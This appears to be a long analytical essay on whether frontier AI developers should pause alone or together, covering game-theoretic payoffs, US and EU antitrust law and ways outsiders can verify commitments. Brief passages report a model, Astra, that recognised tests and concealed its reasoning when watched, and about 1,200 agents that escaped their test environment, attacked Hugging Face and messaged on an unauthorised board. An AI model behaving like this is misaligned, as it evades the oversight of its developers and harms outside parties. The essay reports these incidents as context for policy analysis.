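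Competition for staff may also explain the September match. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a race to the top. If it works as he says, rivals copy safety measures to compete for the same recruits and don't need to trust Anthropic to do so.

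Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice to please Anthropic, which would mislead the companies that hear about it. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, so it draws others into a race toward superintelligence as well as better safeguards.

Recruiting pressure also pushes companies toward measures they can adopt without falling behind, such as admitting evaluators. If a rival adopted the 14-day waiting period, that would be much better evidence that unilateral restraint spreads, because the wait slows the work that decides the race and any developer can begin it alone.

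## Should a developer pause if its rivals have not?

In the autumn of 2026, writers on AI risk argued over whether a careful developer should stop building more capable models while its rivals continued. Nearly all of them wanted a worldwide pause, so the dispute was about what to do without one. A permanent halt needs a much stronger justification than a trial pause of a few weeks, because a developer that plans to resume if no rival follows can limit its loss.

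### The case against stopping alone

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, started the dispute with an essay, *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that stopping is the only ethical course, with no plan for what happens if the race continues. In a long reply, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes SURA's three demands. Companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect others to keep racing. Their employees must quit, including those who work on safety and those who think their employer is better than its competitors. Countries that take the danger seriously must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever other countries do.

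Alexander supports a global pause. He calls working towards one "Plan A" and everything else "Plan C". As Mowshowitz summarises his argument, a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so in many of the futures that go well, companies build superintelligence anyway and manage to make it safe. They would have to get by on a patchwork of existing safety methods until AI systems could take over alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. That requires companies and staff who understand the danger, and they are the ones most likely to listen to a call to stop unilaterally. Alexander also thinks such calls make a global pause less likely.

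In 2023, a contributor to the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that a unilateral pause would favour the least responsible developers. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a global pause has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and that humanity has a 95 per cent chance of surviving with a pause and a 75 per cent chance without one. The overall chance of survival is then 79 per cent. If the careful people leave and the chance of survival without a pause falls to 65 per cent, the chance of a global pause has to rise to about 47 per cent to keep the overall chance at 79 per cent. If it falls only to 74 per cent, a rise to about 24 per cent is enough.

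Mowshowitz thinks the loss is closer to the small one. He accepts that a global pause is unlikely, calls this Alexander's strongest point, and agrees that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone carried it out in full. But he thinks that a campaigner can persuade only a few more people to leave, and that people who quit while raising the alarm obviously help win support for a pause. He expects reasonable versions of the strategy to help even if no global pause comes, though he isn't sure. He also argues that pursuing both plans may be right for the world as a whole without being right for each person or group.

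Few people seem to hold the full view that Alexander attacked. In March he had written in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause", and promised to criticise anyone who did. He cited PauseAI, the largest activist group, which asks mainly for an international treaty. But some people do defend parts of the view. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, said of one researcher, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic."

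### A pause that ends if nobody follows

On 3 November, Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had argued against a weak version of the idea and had admitted this deep in his essay. In Irving's version, a frontier developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped capability research. This could mean stopping only its frontier training runs, or also the small experiments meant to make later models more capable.

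The developer decides for itself what the pause covers. It can stop some existing teams and let others continue, which disrupts other work less than a jointly negotiated pause would. It moves the people whose work has stopped to alignment and products. It invites other companies and countries to help strengthen the definition of the pause over time and make it more compatible with what they do. If others do not pause in response, the developer resumes training.

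Under Irving's plan, one side moves first, but its commitment ends if a specified event occurs. Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 worked the same way. Unlike SURA, Irving's plan covers what happens if the race continues.

Moving staff to products makes the pause cheaper, because the developer can keep earning money. This need not weaken the signal much, because a real halt to capability research reduces the developer's ability to get ahead even if revenue rises. It is a bigger weakness if each developer defines its own pause. A company could count promising experiments as product work, and rivals that paused on different terms would struggle to tell whether they were matching each other.

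Irving also disputes what he takes to be Alexander's view of the game theory, that companies will always agree to a conditional pause more easily than to a unilateral one. The argument is that any company willing to stop alone should also be willing to stop if its rivals do, and some companies would accept only the conditional version. Irving replies that a conditional promise commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which it has to interpret by thinking about their strategy. He says companies tend not to act on that kind of evidence.

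A developer might promise to stop once two named rivals stop. If one rival then announces a halt to large training runs but continues its small experiments, and the other has released nothing for two months, the developer's executives must decide whether this is enough to cancel a training run. Anyone who would rather continue can find a reason to wait. The executives could start a unilateral pause knowing only what their own teams are doing.

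A trial pause does not remove this difficulty, because the developer still has to judge at the end whether anyone followed. But even if the evidence stays unclear, a developer that runs a six-week trial will have paused for six weeks, whereas one that promises to stop after others stop may never pause. The developer gives up less under the conditional promise, though, and a board that mainly fears losing its lead would probably prefer it.

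The AI Futures Project recommends a similar first move on a larger scale. In its reply to Amodei's November essay, Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This pause has no fixed end, so it could be a stronger signal than a six-week trial but also require a much larger sacrifice.

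The project accepts giving up some of the American lead over China because it believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead. If a lead is too short to make AI safe, it makes sense to give up some of it to get an agreement.

### When a trial pays

Suppose a developer loses 1 unit of value in customers, investors and staff for each week it pauses alone, and gains 60 units if its rivals match the pause. In a six-week trial, it loses 6 units whether or not they follow. If *p* is the chance that rivals match the pause, the developer's expected gain is 60*p* − 6, which is positive when *p* is above 10 per cent.

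This assumes that rivals would not have paused anyway. If they might have, the trial has to raise the chance of a general pause by 10 percentage points. A trial that raises it from 5 to 8 per cent is worth only 1.8 units.

The break-even point moves when the assumptions change:

| Situation | Chance of being matched needed |
|---|---|
| Six weeks at 1 unit each | 10% |
| The lead lasts four weeks, and each later week costs 5 | 23% |
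| Resuming unmatched costs a further 10 in credibility | 23% |
| Both a short lead and lost credibility | 34% |
| A failed trial rules out a later one with a 30% chance | 30% |

In the second row, the developer loses 4 units over the weeks when it is still ahead and 10 over the two weeks after its rivals pass it. If it stopped for only four weeks, the required chance would fall to 7 per cent, but its rivals would have less time to respond.

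How much resuming hurts a developer's credibility depends on what it said when it paused. If it announced that it would resume after six weeks unless others joined, it keeps its word by resuming. But it also has to be able to tolerate the consequences of resuming. If its rivals think it can't, they can keep racing while it stays paused.

The last row of the table compares a trial now with one after the next alarming incident. If rivals would match the later trial 30 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 0.3 × 60 − 6, or 12 units. If failure now would make the later trial impossible, the trial now must be worth more than 12 units, so the chance that rivals match it must exceed 30 per cent. If failure would only reduce the later chance to 20 per cent, the break-even chance for a trial now is about 22 per cent.

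A failed pause does not necessarily prevent later ones from succeeding. The United States did not match Gorbachev's first halt to nuclear testing, but his second helped end American tests. Ending a pause abruptly, as Khrushchev did in 1961, does more lasting damage. A developer that wants to be able to try again should therefore give notice before ending a pause.

All these figures depend on what a matched pause is worth. A six-week trial needs only a 1 per cent chance of success if a matched pause is worth 600 instead of 60, but a 30 per cent chance if it is worth 20.

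### How dangerous is it to continue?

A matched pause is worth more if continuing is more dangerous, and the parties disagree widely about how dangerous it is. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander puts the overall chance of disaster at 25 per cent and thinks a really good version of Plan C would succeed at least 90 per cent of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to think anyone could solve alignment with an expected lead of six to 12 months.

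Mowshowitz is less certain than either of them, but he thinks Plan C could fail in several ways. The safety methods might not work, or the companies might carry them out badly. Even if the methods work, what people plan to do with the resulting systems could end in disaster. If each of these had an independent 80 per cent chance of going well, all three would go well only about half the time.

A company that hopes to solve alignment during a short lead needs tests it can trust, and recent results give some reason to doubt that it would have them. Around half the time, OpenAI's model Astra could tell that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.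 None of this shows that Astra is dangerous.

Amodei wrote in his November essay that he believes developers can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this is a promise to stop even if rivals continue. It depends entirely on Anthropic's judgement of the danger, and competition gives Anthropic a reason to underestimate that danger.

Stopping could also be dangerous if nobody started again. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investment, that investors are easily frightened, and that a pause would probably bring a long slump. On this view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks society is unlikely to abandon such a valuable technology for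 very long, and that stopping too little is a far greater danger than stopping too much. Wolajacy's worry hardly applies to a trial pause by one company, since investors could move their money to its rivals, but it matters more if the trial succeeds and everyone stops.

### What a careful developer gains by staying

In September, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, argued for staying at the frontier by saying "You can't do safety from second place" (cited in Shapira, 2026, *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*). If she is right, a developer that loses its lead during a pause also loses some of its ability to make the industry safer. Mowshowitz disagrees. He thinks a company can set an example from second or joint first place, and says Amodei admits this.

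*Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a 2025 LessWrong discussion, contains a more exact version of the argument. One participant imagined an Anthropic employee who puts the chance that AI would kill everyone at 15 per cent if Anthropic built artificial general intelligence and 30 per cent if another company did. Joining the race then seems to reduce the danger. But another participant pointed out that this is true only if Anthropic builds it first and the other companies then don't build their own.

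If Anthropic's system carries a 15 per cent risk, another company's carries a 30 per cent risk, and the risks are independent, building both creates a total risk of 1 − 0.85 × 0.70, or about 40 per cent. That is higher than the 30 per cent risk if only the other company builds one. If Anthropic's research and example also cut the other company's risk to 15 per cent, the total falls to about 28 per cent. A careful developer that stays at the frontier therefore has to make its rivals safer or keep them from finishing.

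The amount of time a halt would gain is just as uncertain. A participant in the same discussion guessed that a halt by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would delay powerful AI by five to ten years, because most other companies followed their lead. This now looks optimistic, because Chinese models are close behind the leading American ones. Still, companies that copy the leaders may slow down if the leaders stop.

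### Is stopping a duty?

Some people think these calculations are the wrong way to decide. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results. Mowshowitz says that building something that might kill everyone seems wrong in this sense. He does not call himself a deontologist, and he accepts that a strong enough case could justify continuing. But he puts the burden of proof on those who continue, and rejects the defence that somebody else would build it anyway.

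In the 2025 discussion, one participant compared the race to a dilemma in which an assassin plans to kill two people but offers to spare one if you kill the other. Accepting would save a life, the participant argued, but it would still be murder. Another replied that people uphold the rule against murder collectively, and breaking it weakens a rule that protects everyone, whereas other AI companies would carry on if Anthropic stopped alone. The first participant doubted that they would, arguing that if a company closed a business worth billions because it feared causing human extinction, this would alarm the public and employees at other companies, and some of them might act.

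Both sides of the moral argument made claims about whether anyone would follow, but they differ most over what to do if nobody does. Someone who judges by consequences can accept Irving's plan in full, since resuming after a failed trial limits the loss, but someone who thinks the work itself is wrong would consider resuming as bad as never having stopped. A company's staff could therefore all support a six-week pause and still disagree about what to do when it ends.

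## What may competing developers lawfully promise each other?

A developer that pauses alone faces little risk under US competition law, but developers that promise each other to pause may be breaking it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, that a Section 1 case requires showing an agreement. A developer that announces unconditionally that it will stop has not made an agreement, but an offer to stop if a competitor does may become one once the competitor accepts.

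### How courts judge agreements between competitors

American courts assess most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price fixing and joint limits on output, as illegal per se, which means they condemn the agreement without considering why the companies made it. If two developers build a safety test together, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, but if they agree only to release fewer or weaker models, it might condemn the agreement outright.

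Lawyers disagree about whether a court would allow a joint pause. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat it as a limit on output, and that good motives would then be unlikely to save it. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects such agreements. This doctrine allows restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work. It might cover two developers that test their models together and hold back releases until they finish, but it is harder to apply to two that simply agree to pause.

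Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. The distinction isn't very sharp, because a badly designed bridge can also kill people who had no part in hiring the engineer.

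### Acting alone, and saying so

OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay were each company's own decision, so they carry little risk under Section 1. The risk stays low if a rival notices and slows down too. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just parallel conduct.

A lawsuit filed on 18 September may test how much public statements help prove an illegal agreement. Four people who pay for chatbots accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI) of agreeing to slow development, which they say makes their subscriptions less valuable. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the complaint relies largely on the events of 12 September, when leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs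 do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

Praising a rival's idea is much weaker evidence of an agreement than promising to carry it out, and Altman and Musk had not endorsed Amodei's whole plan. Private contact between the companies could strengthen the plaintiffs' case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks by then, though Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the talks seemed to be about cooperating on safety rather than a broader slowdown.

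A public promise to stop if others do is legally riskier than a decision to stop. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it, under a separate law against unfair methods of competition. In 2006 the FTC settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. The company's chief executive had told investment analysts on a call that Valassis would raise its prices, but would go back to cutting them if its only rival kept competing for its customers.

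Irving's trial pause, which ends if nobody follows, has the same structure as Valassis's price rise for coupon inserts. But a price rise benefits only the sellers, while a safety pause has a public purpose, and AI executives are addressing governments and voters as well as each other. No court ruled on the Valassis case, and private plaintiffs cannot sue under the law the FTC used.

The legal risk of a promise also depends on how specific it is. Anthropic's June statement is so vague that a legal case based on it would be weak. A pledge that names competitors and sets a deadline looks more like an offer to them.

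Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), suggest that developers reduce the legal risk by committing to pause independently, without discussing their plans. They also suggest that a developer reporting a dangerous capability avoid urging others to stop. This is sensible legally, but it removes the invitation to respond, which is essential to Osgood's method.

### Agreeing on safety standards

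Competitors can share a good deal of technical information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests the same approach for model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques. Talks about release dates, spending on training or the pace of innovation are legally riskier, because developers compete on these things.

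A shared standard can also slow releases. The second step of Amodei's September plan would require a developer whose model reached a certain capability to obtain specified safety certifications before continuing. Each developer would still set its own schedule, which should help in court, but all of them might be waiting for the same certifications. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* adds that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether a competitor's model can pass it.

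Developers also have to avoid turning a minimum standard into a maximum. Clubic describes a European case in which carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. An agreement on minimum safety tests should therefore leave each developer free to do more.

### Agreeing on pace

Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers pause together when a frontier model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. The model's developer stops training and releasing it, and other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. They all restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. Work resumes once the developer whose model failed has analysed the problem and the models meet set safety thresholds.

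The scheme has four versions, and the legal risk depends on what obliges developers to pause.

| Version | Why developers pause | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because each decides for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between them | High, because a court may see a bare limit on output |
| Mutual auditor | Each has a contract with the same auditor | Intermediate |
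| Required pausing | The law | Very low, because they are obeying an order |

The ratings follow Felstead's assessment. He finds the mutual auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement, but notes that one company's failed test would still halt another's work. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing a test in a given year. Each developer's chance of pausing that year would be 10 per cent if it paused only for its own failures, but 41 per cent if all five paused whenever any of them failed. Most of the lost output would come from the link between competitors, which is what concerns a court.

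Alaga and Schuett expected that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, though they said they were not experts in antitrust law. American courts have sometimes found a conspiracy among rivals that dealt only with a common intermediary, so separate contracts may not be enough.

More generally, Felstead points out that a pause works better if developers make firm commitments, notify each other, verify compliance and punish defection, but each of these also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. The vaguest promises are therefore the safest legally, but rivals have the least reason to believe them.

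Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. In a hypothetical case where 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a six-month pause makes the service 5 per cent less valuable, they would lose $300 million and could collect $900 million. Anthropic could pay that from the proceeds of its share offering. Its lawyers may worry more about years of litigation, and about state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

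### Ways to reduce the legal risk

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If a venture's members notify the Justice Department and the FTC, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. Developers could use the act for a joint laboratory that studies how to control AI agents. But the act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, and a pause is mainly such a restriction. Holland & Knight therefore describes the act's protection as partial.

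Developers can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Neither binds private plaintiffs, although according to Mondaq, courts may find official guidance persuasive.

On 17 September Stanley Woodward, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said it was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he said none had asked. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators seeking a broad exemption that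 would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Competitors have had no general guidance on collaboration since December 2024, when the Biden administration withdrew the guidelines dating from 2000. The two agencies began work on a replacement in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described it as still in progress in July. The Justice Department's AI guidance of 3 December covers a separate matter. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging companies' compliance programmes.

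Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed that Congress create a narrow exemption for sharing information. It would cover loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to copy American models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Asianet Newsable reports that lawmakers have added the text to an annual defence bill. As described, the exemption would let developers warn each other about a dangerous model but not agree to stop training.

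Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a legal requirement to stop, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Some proposals would do part of this. In September, senators were discussing a role for federal courts when the government wants to block an unsafe model. Anthropic's draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes, would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Such an order would stop one model without slowing the whole industry, so it would not replace an agreement on pace. In late November, Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* noted that none of the congressional proposals for mandatory safety rules had become law.

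Developers can at least promise each other that they will campaign for such a law. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from jointly seeking legislation, even legislation that would reduce competition. They could lobby together for the mandatory waiting period that Amodei wants, as long as they do not privately agree to observe it before it becomes law.

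### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it covers informal coordination more explicitly. In a discussion of pricing software, Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes that European officials need not prove a formal agreement if they can show a concerted practice or an exchange of information. Conversations about release plans may therefore be riskier in Europe.

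European law also has a written exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, provided that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and substantial competition remains. A limited joint testing programme might qualify, but a halt by every frontier developer would be unlikely to meet the last requirement.

### How serious is the obstacle?

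Altman does not think developers need to wait for an exemption before they start working on safety. He welcomed federal rules but said OpenAI could begin without them, according to a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, said that competition law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, and former FTC chair Lina Khan considers existing laws sufficient. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

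Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination on pace would be legally difficult without government support, and Felstead thinks a company's lawyers might have good reason to advise against a joint pause. These views are compatible with Altman's, because he and Kanter were talking about joint safety work, while Amodei and Felstead were talking about agreements to slow down. Competition law is a reasonable excuse for not signing a joint pause but a weak one for not sharing information about a dangerous flaw, and it doesn't explain a developer's refusal to slow down alone.

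Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that suppressed competition. Another warned that if regulators began trading competition against safety, they could go on to trade it against other political goals.

Many critics suspect that an antitrust exemption would mainly protect the leading companies. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the request sounded like "moat digging", or trying to keep challengers out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar worries among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. If the leading companies could legally agree on how fast to advance, they could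 keep their positions and spend less on competing with each other, even if safety did not improve.

Alaga and Schuett recognised this danger in their own scheme. A leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to delay its competitors, or a lagging one to catch up. Congress could reduce the danger by limiting any exemption to pauses that an independent evaluator starts and ends, and by requiring the evaluator to publish its reasons.

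## How can outsiders check that a commitment is kept?

Rivals that want to match a developer's restraint first have to find out whether it is real. To check a unilateral promise, they need evidence about one company's conduct, and to check a conditional one, they also need evidence that the condition was met and that every other party is complying. Suppose an auditor is right 90 per cent of the time about whether a given developer has halted training. If a fifth developer promises to halt once four others do, and the auditor's errors are independent, the auditor will be right about all five only 59 per cent of the time.

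An imperfect check can still deter cheating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer that promises restraint but races in secret gets 5 if its rivals don't notice, and 2 if they notice and race too. Keeping its promise gets it 4, so cheating has the lower expected payoff once the chance of detection exceeds one third. If undetected cheating were worth 10 instead of 5, the chance would have to exceed three quarters. Both thresholds assume that rivals find out before the cheater has gained much.

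The evidence needed depends on the promise. The table takes four that developers have made or discussed.

| Promise | What an observer would have to see | What outsiders can see now |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard is in place | The safeguard resisting determined attempts to defeat it | Filters on public products, but not the security around the model's weights |
| A model was tested before use | The dates of the tests and of first use, and proof that both involved the same version | The release date and any results the developer publishes |
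| A training run was delayed | The original plan, the actual start, and what the computers did in between | Almost nothing |
| A new model stayed out of research for 14 days | The day training ended, and a record of every job that used the model afterward | Almost nothing |

Outsiders know least about models that a company uses only internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic that had finished training between July and October 2026. Anyone relying on public releases would not have known that these models existed or when a waiting period for them should have begun.

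### The delay nobody outside saw

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its postponed training run, and that nobody outside will see the run begin. The start is easier to verify, since an inspector could record it. But to measure the delay, the inspector also needs to know when the run would otherwise have started, which requires seeing the earlier plan. Even a genuine plan may not show this. If late chip deliveries would have held up the run by four weeks anyway, only two weeks of a six-week delay are restraint.

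Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October provides some evidence, because investors can sue over a materially false statement in it. But the passage that Tech Trenches quotes says only that the company had chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month". It gives neither the old date nor the new one, and it would be true even if the delay were 32 days.

The threat of a lawsuit also protects shareholders rather than the rivals who relied on the delay. Shareholders sue when they lose money, but if Anthropic had secretly kept to its schedule, they might have gained, and the rivals would have lost. Anthropic filed the prospectus five weeks before it announced the 14-day waiting period, but it could repeat both promises, with dates, in its later reports to investors, where false statements also carry liability.

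Outsiders can better check a commitment if the developer's plan is recorded before anyone has a reason to change it. In comments to a US government agency, Anthropic (2023) proposed that developers register each model with their government before training it, listing the computing facilities, safety plans and intended completion date. A regulator could then compare the plan with what happened.

A developer could do something similar without a regulator by publishing a cryptographic hash of its training schedule. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, which reveals nothing useful about a long, detailed document but changes if anyone alters a single letter. When the developer later releases the schedule, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the document is the original. However, a developer could publish hashes of several schedules and later reveal whichever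 suited it, so an official register with one entry per model would be safer. Neither method stops a developer from recording an unrealistically early date to claim credit for a delay. Staff assignments and contracts for computing power would help an inspector spot this.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can see a company's plans and internal records directly, which is why Amodei called embedding evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on the pace of development. Holland & Knight says this requires no coordination between competitors, so a company can begin without the antitrust risks of a joint pause.

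Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to CNA. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, at this level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. The highest level adds access similar to an employee's, and so far only METR's six-person team has it. A rival cannot rely on evaluators at the lowest level to report a broken promise, because Anthropic could refuse to let them publish.

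Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. METR still depends on developers for the access it needs to do its work, and each developer chooses whom to admit.

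So far, METR has kept its role as an outside evaluator despite criticizing Anthropic. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. This one case cannot show how Anthropic would treat an evaluator that accused it of breaking a promise, particularly now that its shares trade publicly.

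The right to publish has been the most disputed term. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control, though both had publicly endorsed editorial independence in September. By 8 October Anthropic had softened its position, telling Reuters that established evaluators control their own conclusions but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones.

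OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the company would notice. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the terms let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

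Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. The terms support his argument, since OpenAI provides access according to what each evaluation requires. An assessor studying a model's intentions may never see a training schedule, so Apollo could do its job well and still be unable to tell whether OpenAI had kept a promise to delay.

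Evaluators also have limited time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks have teams of resident examiners. How much this matters depends on the promise. Six people can easily establish when a training run began, but they cannot read every record of how staff used a model.

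Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay does not mention anyone checking the 14-day wait or logging which jobs use the new model. If Anthropic kept such a log, an evaluator could examine a random sample, such as 100 jobs out of 1,000. If 50 of the 1,000 jobs broke the rule, the evaluator would almost certainly find at least one. If ten did, the chance would be about 65 per cent, and if only one did, 10 per cent. Sampling would expose a company that ignored the rule, but it would often miss an occasional breach. The evaluator would also have to decide whether each job was really safety research, which the rule exempts.

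### Investigations, employees and the law

After an incident, investigators can work from the records it left. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI admitted that its AI was responsible. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI removed nonpublic data from the final report and changed its structure, tone and emphasis, though the researchers said their main conclusions had not changed.

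Such an investigation starts only if somebody notices that something is wrong. Hugging Face noticed because it was the victim. If a developer uses a new model for research during a waiting period, no other company's systems are broken into, so there is no outside victim to notice. Investigations can also take longer than the restraint they are meant to verify. METR's study of AI-driven research at Anthropic lasted 11 weeks, almost twice as long as the postponement and more than five times as long as the waiting period.

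Employees might notice a secret breach sooner. If 100 people know that a company has broken its word, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. In practice the chances are not independent, because colleagues face the same pressure to stay quiet, and those who own shares in the company could lose money by exposing the breach. CNA reports that METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would let employees speak without approaching a regulator or journalist themselves.

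Some laws now support these checks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Audit requirements such as those in Illinois's SB 315 go further than disclosure because someone other than the developer must examine its conduct.

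These laws mainly concern safety practices, and none of them limits how fast AI is developed. But California prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their own frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If Anthropic wrote the 14-day wait into its framework, deliberately lying about observing it could be illegal. Amodei says the company hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time.

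State rules could also disappear. Tech Trenches reports that the draft federal bill Anthropic circulated in October would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic later said it would revise that wording.

### Counting computing power

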